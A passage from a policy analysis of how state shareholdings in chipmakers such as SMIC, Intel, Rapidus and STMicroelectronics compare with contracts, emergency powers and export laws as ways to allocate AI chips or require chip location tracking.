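|---|---|---|
| CICT | 13.5% | Lu Guoqing, its former chairman; Chen Shanzhi, a vice president |
| Big Fund, first phase | 6.8% | Huang Dengshan, a vice president; Yang Lumin, president of the fund's manager |
| Big Fund, second phase | 1.5% | The same two |
| Four smaller investors | 1.6% | None |

Together these investors own about 23.3 percent of SMIC. If 70 percent of all votes were cast at a shareholder meeting, the investors would need only about a quarter of the other votes cast to pass an ordinary resolution. CICT could also propose a special meeting by itself, because SMIC's articles give that right to holders of 10 percent.

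Four of SMIC's nine directors come from CICT or the Big Fund. Four others are independent, and the ninth is the chairman, Liu Xunfeng, who previously ran the chemicals group Shanghai Huayi and was its Communist Party secretary. If Liu sided with the four state-linked directors, they would have a majority.

SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) states that nobody controls the company, because no single shareholder has 30 percent of the shares or nominates half of the board, and its large shareholders are not acting together. This argument is reasonable for unrelated private investors but less convincing for the state shareholders CICT and the Big Fund, since the central government could give both the same instruction. STMicroelectronics, by contrast, treats France and Italy's joint holding of about 28 percent as a controlling one.

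As part of a share deal in September 2025, two months before the Journal's report, SMIC's large shareholders also promised to respect its independence and not to interfere in its business "beyond" their authority. These promises bind CICT and the Big Fund, but they do not prevent a ministry from contacting SMIC's managers directly.

### How the Big Fund works

The Big Fund is a company set up in September 2014, and its shareholders include the finance ministry and 15 other investors, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of Hua Hong Semiconductor, another Chinese foundry. Hua Hong says the fund focuses mainly on wafer manufacturing. The government has since added a second and a third phase, each a separate company. Sino IC Capital, a management firm, runs the first two phases under contract, and several people are directors of both.

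The Big Fund can invest in a chipmaker's parent company or in a subsidiary that owns a particular factory, and at SMIC it has done both. In June 2026 SMIC bought out the minority owners of a Beijing subsidiary and paid them in new SMIC shares. The Big Fund's first phase exchanged its 32 percent stake in the subsidiary for 357 million shares in the parent, which it cannot sell for a year.

Meanwhile, the fund was reducing its older holding in SMIC, from about 617 million Hong Kong shares at the start of 2025 to 225 million in June 2026. Selling shares gives a fund money it can use for other chip projects, but each sale also reduces its votes.

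As a shareholder, the Big Fund can vote, seek board seats and negotiate further rights when it invests. It can also decline to invest again, which gives it bargaining power whenever a company needs money for a factory. It has no publicly known right to choose SMIC's customers.

### Who controls the advanced factory

SMIC makes advanced chips at a joint venture in Shanghai, Semiconductor Manufacturing South China (SMSC). State money matters much more there than at the parent company. Under a December 2025 agreement, the three phases of the Big Fund own a combined 32.6 percent of SMSC, and two funds backed by the city of Shanghai own another 19.2 percent. Together, these public funds own just over half of SMSC, while SMIC owns 41.6 percent.

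Even so, SMIC controls SMSC. SMIC explains that it can appoint most of the directors, who can veto certain important matters. The public funds accepted this arrangement although they provided most of the capital. If they had wanted to use their ownership to decide which designers got wafers, they could have asked for a majority on this board, which is much closer to production than the parent company's.

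The December agreement raised SMSC's registered capital from $6.5 billion to almost $10.1 billion. The Big Fund's third phase took about $840 million of the increase, and SMIC itself took about $1.7 billion. This money affects customers indirectly by paying for capacity, but the ownership terms do not reserve that capacity for any particular company.

### The Party inside the company

The state can also influence SMIC through the Communist Party. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in any company with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to support that organization's activities. These rules also apply to private companies. SMIC has about 20,000 employees, so it almost certainly has at least three Party members.

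The Party's role in a company depends partly on who owns it. In state-owned companies, the Party committee normally discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private companies, the committee's formal job is mainly to encourage the company to follow the law and Party policy. SMIC is hard to classify because it has large state shareholders but denies having a controlling shareholder. It is not publicly known how its Party organization takes part in decisions about customers.

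Several directors have held senior Party posts elsewhere. Lu was Party secretary at CICT, and Yang is deputy Party secretary at Sino IC Capital. In a letter to shareholders in March 2026, Liu wrote that SMIC should "serve the overall interests", a phrase common in Party documents. The phrase suggests that SMIC's leaders take national goals seriously, but it gives no guidance on which customers should get wafers.

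### The report about Huawei

The main evidence on allocation is a single Journal report, which Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* dates to 12 November 2025. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted it the next day as Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025), *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*.

Wei and colleagues, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, wrote that shortages had become so severe that the government had begun intervening in how SMIC's output was distributed. Officials were "trying to give priority" to Huawei, which uses SMIC's technology to make AI chips. It is unclear from that wording how far the officials succeeded.

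Later accounts stated the claim more firmly. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* described the authorities as rationing SMIC's output. OODA Loop's *China's AI chip pivot accelerates as US export restrictions bite* described officials as overseeing the allocation of scarce high-end parts. Both relied on the Journal, so neither independently confirms the claim.

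It is also not publicly known how many wafers officials redirected, which customers lost them or how long the priority lasted. Without these details, we cannot tell whether officials changed a large part of SMIC's production plan or settled a few disputes in Huawei's favour. SMIC is not known to have confirmed the report.

Huawei would still decide which AI developers get the finished chips even if it had priority at SMIC, so a government that wanted to favour a particular developer would also have to influence Huawei's sales.

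The shortage is much better documented. Wei and colleagues reported that the AI company DeepSeek had delayed a model because it lacked chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told the Journal that Chinese output would fall short of domestic demand even if it were five times the estimates. MetaX, a Shanghai chip designer, was working around the shortage by linking several smaller chips made with older technology, an approach that uses more electricity.

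Chip designers continued to compete for SMIC's capacity in 2026. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) identified limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Officials or SMIC's managers could decide which designers have to wait, or it could depend on the prices customers are willing to pay.

### SMIC's own explanation

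SMIC says that it plans capacity around market demand, that its sales staff agree on quantities with customers, and that a planning department then schedules production to match the orders.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, gave a similar explanation in November 2026. He said SMIC had reallocated capacity because demand from Chinese customers, who accounted for 90.8 percent of third-quarter revenue, was growing faster than overall demand. Ma (2026) reported this in the state-run Global Times, in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

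Zhao's comments are consistent with the Journal's report. He was explaining a shift towards Chinese customers as a group, and the products he mentioned included controller chips and specialty memory. Officials could still have asked SMIC to put Huawei ahead of other Chinese designers of AI processors.

SMIC is also raising prices, which discourages some orders and so helps ration its capacity. James reported that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company told customers to expect "fairer pricing". The 93.7 percent figure covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which use older processes, so it shows little about the queue for 7-nanometre wafers.

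SMIC's managers might favour Huawei even without government instruction. Huawei's newest phone processors and Ascend AI chips both use N+3, an improved version of SMIC's 7-nanometre process, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Large production runs help a foundry raise its yields, so a customer with steady orders for phone and data-centre chips may be worth more to SMIC than a startup with one design.

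### From ownership to allocation

It is somewhat plausible that state ownership explains Huawei's priority at SMIC. State investors have enough votes to influence the board, their representatives fill four of its seats, and public funds own most of the advanced factory. A chairman who wants to keep the job would probably listen if officials asked for help with a national goal.

Several facts fit poorly with the idea that owning SMIC shares helps an investor get wafers. If it did, CICT should be among the main beneficiaries. But in 2025 CICT's subsidiary Datang Holdings and its related companies brought in only $17 million, less than 0.2 percent of SMIC's revenue, even though the two sides had agreed a limit of $36 million. Huawei, which reportedly got priority, is not among SMIC's disclosed large shareholders.

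The state may use its shares to pursue national policy rather than to help the companies that hold them. But its holding was shrinking when the intervention reportedly began. During 2025, the combined stake of CICT and the first two phases of the Big Fund fell from about 24.2 to 21.3 percent. Officials apparently did not think they needed more votes to gain more influence over production.

A board vote would also be a clumsy way to get SMIC to prioritize a customer. An official who wanted Huawei's order filled first could speak to senior managers directly, without calling a meeting or persuading five directors.

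The Chinese government's influence over SMIC may not depend on its shareholding, mainly because it could direct a private foundry in much the same way. A private foundry would still need permits to build factories, loans from state-owned banks and, in many cases, subsidies. SMIC recorded $223 million of government funding in 2025. The government also influences demand, since it reportedly ordered state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips. A private foundry that ignored an official request could therefore lose funding, permits and customers.

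The government's political authority adds to this pressure. Executives of private Chinese companies know that regulators can halt a project or open an investigation, and that courts are unlikely to overrule a major national policy. An American company or its shareholders can at least sue the government, as an Intel shareholder has done, and expect a judge to consider the case.

### Official guidance to private companies

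China has no privately owned foundry with SMIC's technology, so nobody can compare how officials treat SMIC with how they treat a private equivalent. The closest comparison is with large technology companies that buy AI chips, such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Private investors and founders control these companies, yet officials have restricted which chips they may use.

In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told several of these companies to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, later described the policy as a ban on Nvidia's AI chips. Chinese alternatives used more electricity, and local governments offered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent incentives to help with the higher power bills.

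This was a considerable demand, because the companies had good commercial reasons to want Nvidia's chips, as their engineers already used its software. Officials used regulation and subsidies to interfere with a decision as ordinary as a foundry's choice of customers.

The comparison is imperfect because the state owns small stakes in parts of some private technology companies. Since 2021, a state-backed fund has held 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, with the right to appoint a director. But that stake seems mainly to concern online content, and a director of one subsidiary could not have imposed a policy on several companies.

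Stopping a company from importing a chip is also easier than supervising a foundry's production. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether SMIC delayed a startup's wafers to help Huawei or because the design had a fault. Directors who receive regular briefings could help officials notice that SMIC was ignoring a request. State ownership might therefore make requests about production easier to enforce, even if officials could make them without holding shares.

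### What the shares add

State ownership has most clearly affected how much SMIC can produce. Public funds have paid for a large part of its advanced factory, and CSIS puts Chinese government support for chip self-sufficiency at more than $100 billion. Private investors might not have financed as much capacity for a company that American export controls cut off from the best equipment. The government could have provided the money as grants or loans, but shares let it recover some of the cost when SMIC does well.

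Owning shares probably also helps officials choose SMIC's leaders and learn about its plans, but these benefits are hard to separate from the Party's influence over the same people. Yang represents an investor and holds a Party post in the firm that manages that investor's money, so a request from Yang carries the authority of both the investor and the Party.

If the Chinese government sold its entire 23 percent stake in SMIC to private Chinese investors, it would lose votes and probably some board seats. But SMIC would still depend on official permits, state banks and customers that follow government policy, so Huawei would probably keep whatever priority it has. If a foreign investment fund bought the stake instead, it might win several board seats, but it could hardly get SMIC to serve a rival chip designer before Huawei if the Chinese government objected.

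Shareholding alone explains little of the reported state control over SMIC. France and Italy have a larger share of the votes at STMicroelectronics than Chinese state investors have at SMIC, but they are not known to have chosen STMicroelectronics' customers.

Huawei may come to depend less on SMIC. Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese chipmakers, with strong government backing, plan to increase output of advanced chips fivefold, and that several companies linked to Huawei are among those expanding or preparing to start production. If the Huawei-linked companies succeed, the government could help Huawei by supporting their factories, and SMIC would have more capacity for other chip designers.

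## Whether ownership could decide which customers get chips

Of these chipmakers, SMIC is the only one where officials have reportedly changed who gets wafers, and the state's shares may have had nothing to do with it. To compare the shareholdings, suppose a government wants a chipmaker to reserve 20 percent of a factory's most advanced output for buyers the government names, such as defence contractors or domestic AI developers.

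### What a reservation involves

If a factory makes 10,000 advanced wafers a month, the named buyers would get 2,000. If they pay $18,000 a wafer and other customers would have paid $20,000, the company gives up $4 million a month, or $48 million a year. If the named buyers took only 1,200 wafers and the company had to hold the capacity for the other 800, it would lose up to $16 million of sales a month. A workable reservation therefore needs a price, a rule about who pays for unused capacity and a date after which the company can sell that capacity to someone else.

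The government would also have to name the right buyers, since an AI developer on a foundry's list would get no chips unless a chip designer ordered them on its behalf.

Promising named buyers a fifth of a factory's output for several years would probably need the board's approval. Directors could defend the promise most easily if those buyers paid a fair price or covered the cost of unused capacity.

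Customers might be a greater legal threat than shareholders. A designer with a contract for guaranteed capacity could sue if the company gave that capacity to someone else, without having to show that the directors had acted in bad faith. A designer that only hoped to place an order would have no such claim.

### The shareholdings compared

The table assumes that the company's managers do not want to make the reservation and asks what the state could do about it.

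| Case | Who would decide | What the state's shares allow | What other shareholders could do | What the state would use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Managers, probably with the board | Propose it, but vote for it only if the board agrees; no power to compel or block | Sue the directors on Intel's behalf, though the business judgment rule protects a careful decision | Purchases such as Secure Enclave; priority orders under the Defense Production Act, which need no shares |
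| US Steel-type veto | Managers and the board | Block listed decisions; US Steel's list does not cover customers | Reject the veto when the company asks them to change its charter | A purchase contract |
| Rapidus, normal times | Managers and the board | Propose it; no power to compel; block it only if the contract also shares core technology | Outvote the state; sue the directors | Subsidy conditions and approval of the business plan |
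| Rapidus, in distress | A board the state could replace | Compel it through new directors | Dispute the emergency in court; sue the new directors | Conditions on rescue money |
| STMicroelectronics | Managing board, perhaps with the supervisory board | Propose it through nominees; neither state can compel it, but each could block it in the supervisory board | Ask a Dutch court to investigate | Subsidy conditions; EU priority orders in a supply crisis |
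| TSMC | Managers, probably with the board | Propose it through one director; no power to compel or block | Sue the directors | Export permits and approval of foreign investments |
| SMIC | Managers, probably with the board | Propose it; the four state-linked directors need a fifth vote to compel or block it | Little, if the request comes from the government | Direct requests, backed by permits, loans and subsidies |

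Rapidus in distress is the only case in which the state could use its existing votes to get the reservation over the board's objections. IPA, the agency that holds the state's shares, could then replace the directors with people who supported the plan. But the most likely emergency is that Rapidus runs out of money, and a foundry that has run out of money probably has too few orders, so the named buyers could get wafers by ordering them. The extra votes would be more useful if another trigger, such as false accounts, occurred while the factory was full.

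In normal times, IPA would need a lot of support from other shareholders. Japanese law lets shareholders of a company like Rapidus vote only on matters listed in the Companies Act or the company's charter, so a shareholder that wants to direct the business usually has to propose a change to the charter. That change requires two-thirds of the votes cast. If every shareholder voted, IPA would need about 55 percentage points on top of its own 11.5.

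France and Italy would first have to agree on which customers STMicroelectronics should supply, and this could be difficult if each wanted wafers for its own carmakers.

If SMIC reserved chips for a buyer that is also a large shareholder, its other shareholders would have some protection. Hong Kong's listing rules require a company to set annual limits on regular sales to such a buyer, and the other shareholders must approve the largest deals. The rules would limit SMIC's ability to reserve chips for CICT, its biggest shareholder, but not for Huawei.

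A government could write a veto that came close to reserving chips for chosen customers. Suppose a chipmaker's charter required government consent to sell more than 80 percent of its advanced output to buyers outside an official list. Without that consent, the company could sell the remaining 20 percent only to listed buyers. But those buyers, knowing this, could hold out for a very low price, and the company might prefer to leave its machines idle. To prevent that, the government would have to add terms on price and minimum orders, which would make the veto more like a supply contract.

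### Buying the output: MP Materials

A government that wants a fifth of a factory's output can also offer to buy that output. In July 2025 the US Defense Department combined a purchase agreement with a shareholding in MP Materials, which runs the only operating rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for electric motors and weapons. China makes around 90 percent of the world's high-performance rare-earth magnets, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025).

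The department invested $400 million in preferred stock convertible into ordinary shares and also received warrants. Together these came to 15 percent of the company, assuming the department converted all the stock and exercised all the warrants. It agreed to lend MP another $150 million for refining equipment. The law firm Hogan Lovells also lists up to $350 million in further purchases of preferred stock.

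The department also guarantees MP a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the main rare-earth ingredient in these magnets. If the market price is lower, the department pays the difference. At the average price MP received in 2024, $51, the payment would be $59 a kilogram. MP says it produced 2,599 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2025. At that level of production and the 2024 price, the government would pay about $153 million a year.

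The purchase agreement covers a new magnet factory in Northlake, Texas, with a planned capacity of 7,000 tonnes a year. MP Materials' *Form 10-K* (2026) states that the department has the right to buy every magnet the factory makes, though commercial customers may buy them instead. The department also guarantees that the factory will earn at least $140 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, a figure that rises over time. If the factory earned $100 million, the department would owe $40 million. The department receives the first $30 million of earnings above $140 million and half of anything above $170 million, so it would collect $45 million in a year when the factory earned $200 million.

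This right goes much further than a 20 percent reservation. It comes entirely from the purchase agreement, without which a 15 percent shareholder would have no claim on the magnets. The department also avoided a conflict with MP's existing customers by choosing a factory that MP had not yet built. General Motors had already committed to buying magnets from MP's older plant in Texas, and Apple invested $500 million there within a week of the government's announcement.

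The shares helped the department recover some of the cost. MP's stock rose from $30 to $63 in the two weeks after the announcement, largely because the government had promised to support its prices and buy its products. Without a stake, the department would have paid for those promises while private shareholders kept the whole gain. Kannan and colleagues also point out that a guaranteed price for one company makes it harder for new competitors to enter. A guarantee for Intel alone could do the same to other foundries with American factories.

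A government could make a similar purchase agreement with a chip factory. In the earlier example, 2,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each would cost $480 million a year, and the government could recover most of that by reselling them to the named designers. But each designer would need a chip design made for that factory's process, and preparing one can take years. Unsold AI chips would also lose value quickly, unlike stockpiled magnets. The US government already pays Intel for defence chips in a similar way through the Secure Enclave programme, which it set up before it owned any Intel shares.

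Congress may limit how the Pentagon makes such deals. A Senate defence panel proposed an oversight board, required briefings and safeguards on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

### Emergency law without shares: Nexperia

The Dutch government acted much faster at Nexperia, a chipmaker in which it owned no shares. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in very large numbers, so the case did not involve AI processors.

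On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia, its future as a Dutch and European company, or Europe's supply of its chips. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) attributes the order to serious failings in how Nexperia was run and says normal production could continue.

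The United States had also been putting pressure on Nexperia. It had placed Wingtech on an export blacklist in December 2024, and on the day of the Dutch order it extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) describes these measures and notes that a company can challenge an order like the Dutch one in court but must obey it in the meantime.

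The order worked like a very broad golden share. The minister could stop any decision he considered harmful, not just those on a fixed list, and he did not need to pay Nexperia or get its agreement. But the published description of the order contains no instruction to supply particular customers.

In a separate court case, some of Nexperia's board members asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the company. In October the court suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Wingtech's holding company kept the remaining share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information, according to Rechtspraak.nl's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*.

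The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government was not responsible for the suspension or the transfer of shares. The court said the minister's order played no part in its decision, which it based on Nexperia's own interests. The administrator and the temporary director do not work for the minister, so if he had asked them to favour Dutch buyers, they would have had to consider whether that was good for Nexperia.

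China responded in October by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where the company finishes many of its chips. Carmakers feared serious shortages. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order to improve relations between the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company. Taylor Wessing (2025) suggests he may have done so because of pressure from the car industry. By December the Chinese factory had resumed some deliveries.

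The dispute continued after the government suspended its order. Nexperia still had to report to the government under the order, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and upheld the chief executive's suspension, according to Dutch News' *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Vimal's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* (2026) reported that the administrator kept control of the shares and that Wingtech criticized the ruling.

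Karremans got his veto within a day, but it did not secure the chip supply he wanted to protect. Dutch law could not make a factory in China ship its products, and a large Dutch shareholding would not have done so either. A government that used emergency powers to reserve advanced chips could face similar retaliation if making them depended on another country's packaging plants, memory chips or machines.

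The EU has a more direct way to allocate chips in an emergency. During a declared supply crisis, its 2023 Chips Act lets the European Commission require certain publicly supported chip factories to accept priority orders and fill them first.

### Putting American buyers first through export rules

In September 2025 US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give American customers priority for AI chips (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). According to a summary on Mondaq, a company that wanted to export advanced chips would have had to certify that it had first offered them to American buyers, that it had no backlog of American orders and that the export would not create one.

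The Senate passed the defence bill with this measure in October by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. The House version had nothing comparable, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had urged senators to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). In early December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the measure was expected to fail. Negotiators left it out of the final text, according to a news report that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted.

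Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act disagreed about whether Chinese orders make American customers wait. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that Nvidia could in theory stop making H20s, a weaker chip designed for China, and make more of its advanced Blackwell chips for Americans. That works only if both chips need the same scarce factory capacity or components. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* argues that the act would also restrict older chips that pose no threat to national security. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales.

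Much of the idea became policy anyway. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, and of similar products. It had previously refused nearly all such requests. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must certify that:

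- its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for advanced chips, allowing for normal waiting times;
- producing the chips will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

If Nvidia has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it can send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. American buyers therefore always receive at least two-thirds of the combined total. The condition on foundry capacity also affects how Nvidia uses its wafers at TSMC, although the US government has no reported stake in either company.

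This rule still falls short of the 20 percent reservation. It puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones but not ahead of customers in Europe or the Gulf. It also treats all American buyers alike, so a large cloud company could buy everything and leave a defence contractor with nothing. Nvidia can avoid the conditions by not selling to China. The condition on foundry capacity is hard to check, because officials would have to work out what a foundry would have made without the Chinese order.

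Banks has since tried to write these protections into law. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which he introduced in April, would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that an export licence would not reduce Americans' supply of AI chips or major components such as high-bandwidth memory. The earlier GAIN AI Act would instead have required exporters to offer their chips to Americans first. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the newer bill because it does not want American firms to "wait in line" behind customers in hostile countries.

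By July, the Senate's draft of the next defence bill included a version of the act, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That version would also impose an 18-month ban on exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export bills on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three of those bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

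None of these bills had become law by 5 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of them would pass, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

### Whether shares make these tools more useful

There is a strong case that owning shares in a chipmaker gives a government little extra control over which customers get chips. The United States can set conditions on how Nvidia uses TSMC's capacity without owning part of either company. Taiwan's stake in TSMC does not let it choose any of the company's customers. At MP Materials, the Defense Department's claim on the company's magnets comes from a contract that it could have signed without buying stock.

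A regulator can often demand better information than an owner, though supporters of state shareholding can reply that it gives officials better access to a company. A company that wants to sell H200s to China must tell the government how many it has shipped to American customers, and officials can check the answer. Intel does not have to give the government, its largest shareholder, comparable figures, but its executives brief the Commerce Department regularly, and an official who knows about a shortage early has more time to respond.

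The argument that shares create a lasting relationship is more convincing. MP's price guarantee and purchase agreement last ten years, but the department can keep its stock for longer and would then have a reason to negotiate another contract. A chipmaker might also invest more readily in a factory for defence customers if it expected the government to remain involved. Still, an owner can sell its shares early, as the Commerce Department is now free to do at Intel.

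Shares also give officials a financial reason to find customers for a chipmaker, as when they lobbied Apple on Intel's behalf. But shares give them no reason to reserve wafers for buyers who pay less, because an owner normally gains most when the company sells to the highest bidder. The incentive to favor the highest bidder is still weak, because a government with 6 percent of a company would bear only about $3 million of the $48 million annual cost in the earlier example, and other shareholders would bear the rest.

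A shareholding is probably most useful for deciding which customers get chips when a company needs money to build a factory. The government can then negotiate for stock and a right to buy part of the output together, as the Defense Department did with MP. It could get the same purchase right in return for a grant or loan, but stock lets taxpayers benefit if the government's orders raise the company's value. The Commerce Department's share agreement with Intel included no purchase right.

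## Whether ownership could impose security features or compute controls

Besides priority for certain buyers, a government might want a chipmaker's AI chips to report their location, so that officials can spot smuggling, or want a foundry to turn away a customer that is secretly buying for a blacklisted company. Location reporting concerns how engineers design a chip. Turning away such a customer is mostly a matter of export law, which a chipmaker must obey whoever owns it.

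### How a chip could report its location

In the simplest method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so another machine cannot reply in its place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 150*t* km of the server. A chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

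A stricter feature would stop the chip working without a valid licence. The chip's vendor might issue licences that last 90 days and renew them only for approved owners, so a smuggled chip would shut down within three months. But a fault in the licensing system could also shut down legally bought chips, and a thief who stole the vendor's signing key could keep smuggled chips running. Intel introduced a milder version for commercial reasons in 2023, when it began selling licences that switch on extra functions in some of its server processors.

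The designer normally decides whether a chip has such a feature, because the designer chooses where to store the key and writes the low-level software that checks it. TSMC makes Intel's Gaudi 3 AI processor, for example, but Intel decides what goes into it.

A government stake in Intel therefore gives more control than one in Rapidus, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Rapidus could refuse to make AI chips that lacked a location feature, but no customer has committed to large orders, and designers could go to TSMC instead. It could hardly add a circuit secretly to a customer's chip, since no designer would trust it again after finding out.

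### What the Intel stake could achieve

Intel's shareholders do not vote on product features, so the US government would have to persuade the company's managers. Lutnick could raise the idea at one of his regular meetings with Tan. Intel might agree to a cheap location check, but it would have good reason to resist a licence lock on its server processors, because customers who disliked the lock could buy from AMD.

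Even if Intel agreed to add security features or compute controls, most of the chips that worry export officials would still lack them, because Nvidia designs those chips and TSMC makes them. Intel sells few AI processors.

Intel might help indirectly, because an AI server also contains a general-purpose processor, which could report the whole machine's location. Nvidia's plan to buy custom Intel processors would put more of them next to its AI chips. But this check would be much easier to avoid than one inside the AI chip, because a smuggler could move the AI chips to a server with a different processor. Nvidia also sells systems built around its own general-purpose processors.

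Nvidia has already moved toward such controls without a government shareholder. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. Nvidia made the announcement the day before two House committees interviewed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, so political pressure was probably one of its reasons.

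### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options:

- regular audits or stock counts at the place where the buyer keeps the chips;
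- regular certificates from an American company that it still controls all of its chips;
- location checks that exchange signals with a trusted server;
- other methods that Commerce approves.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department would choose among the options, and that one would be enough. If the department relied on audits, the act could take effect without changes to any chips.

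A House committee approved a later version of the bill in March 2026. Its main requirement, as quoted by Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim, would give Commerce up to a year to impose a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce would have to do this only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. That wording suits location software that Nvidia could install soon, but it might exclude a licence lock that needed new hardware.

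Rehman objects that a year is too long, and that an owner who expects a "periodic" inspection can move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive. The second objection is serious if Commerce chooses audits, although the department could presumably solve the problem with surprise visits.

The industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed the interview and noted that the representatives had put nothing in writing. Nvidia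 did not comment, but its Fleet Intelligence announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account.

Smuggling cases have helped the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee approved it 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. A June version by Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, would start with a study of which mechanisms would work and how to encourage the industry to adopt them.

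Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bill in the summer. Leaders in Congress nevertheless agreed to attach it and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, but it had not become law by 5 December 2026.

Supporters argue that tracking chips would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without it officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous licensing, which lets smugglers divert large numbers of chips. The argument depends on how well tracking works. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats location verification as a key proposal against large-scale smuggling and examines its cost and practicality.

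A law has a clear advantage over a shareholding because it applies to every company selling the same kind of chip. If only Intel had to track its processors, buyers who wanted to avoid tracking would choose a competitor. The Chip Security Act would cover Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

### Buying chips that have the feature

A government can also specify security features in a purchase contract, without owning shares. The US government already pays Intel for defence chips through Secure Enclave and could ask for a location check or a licence lock in those chips. It would be paying Intel for the extra work.

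Large orders can also change what a company sells to its other customers. In 2007 the US Defense Department told its agencies to buy computers with a Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that stores encryption keys, where available. Computer makers came to include the chip in ordinary business machines, though Microsoft's later requirements for Windows probably did more to spread it.

The government would find it harder to require security features in AI chips through its purchases, because cloud companies buy far more of them than it does. A location check in Intel's defence chips would not help trace an Nvidia processor on its way to China.

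| Route | Chips it could reach | What the government must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in Intel | Intel's own designs | Persuade Intel's managers | Buyers can choose AMD or Nvidia |
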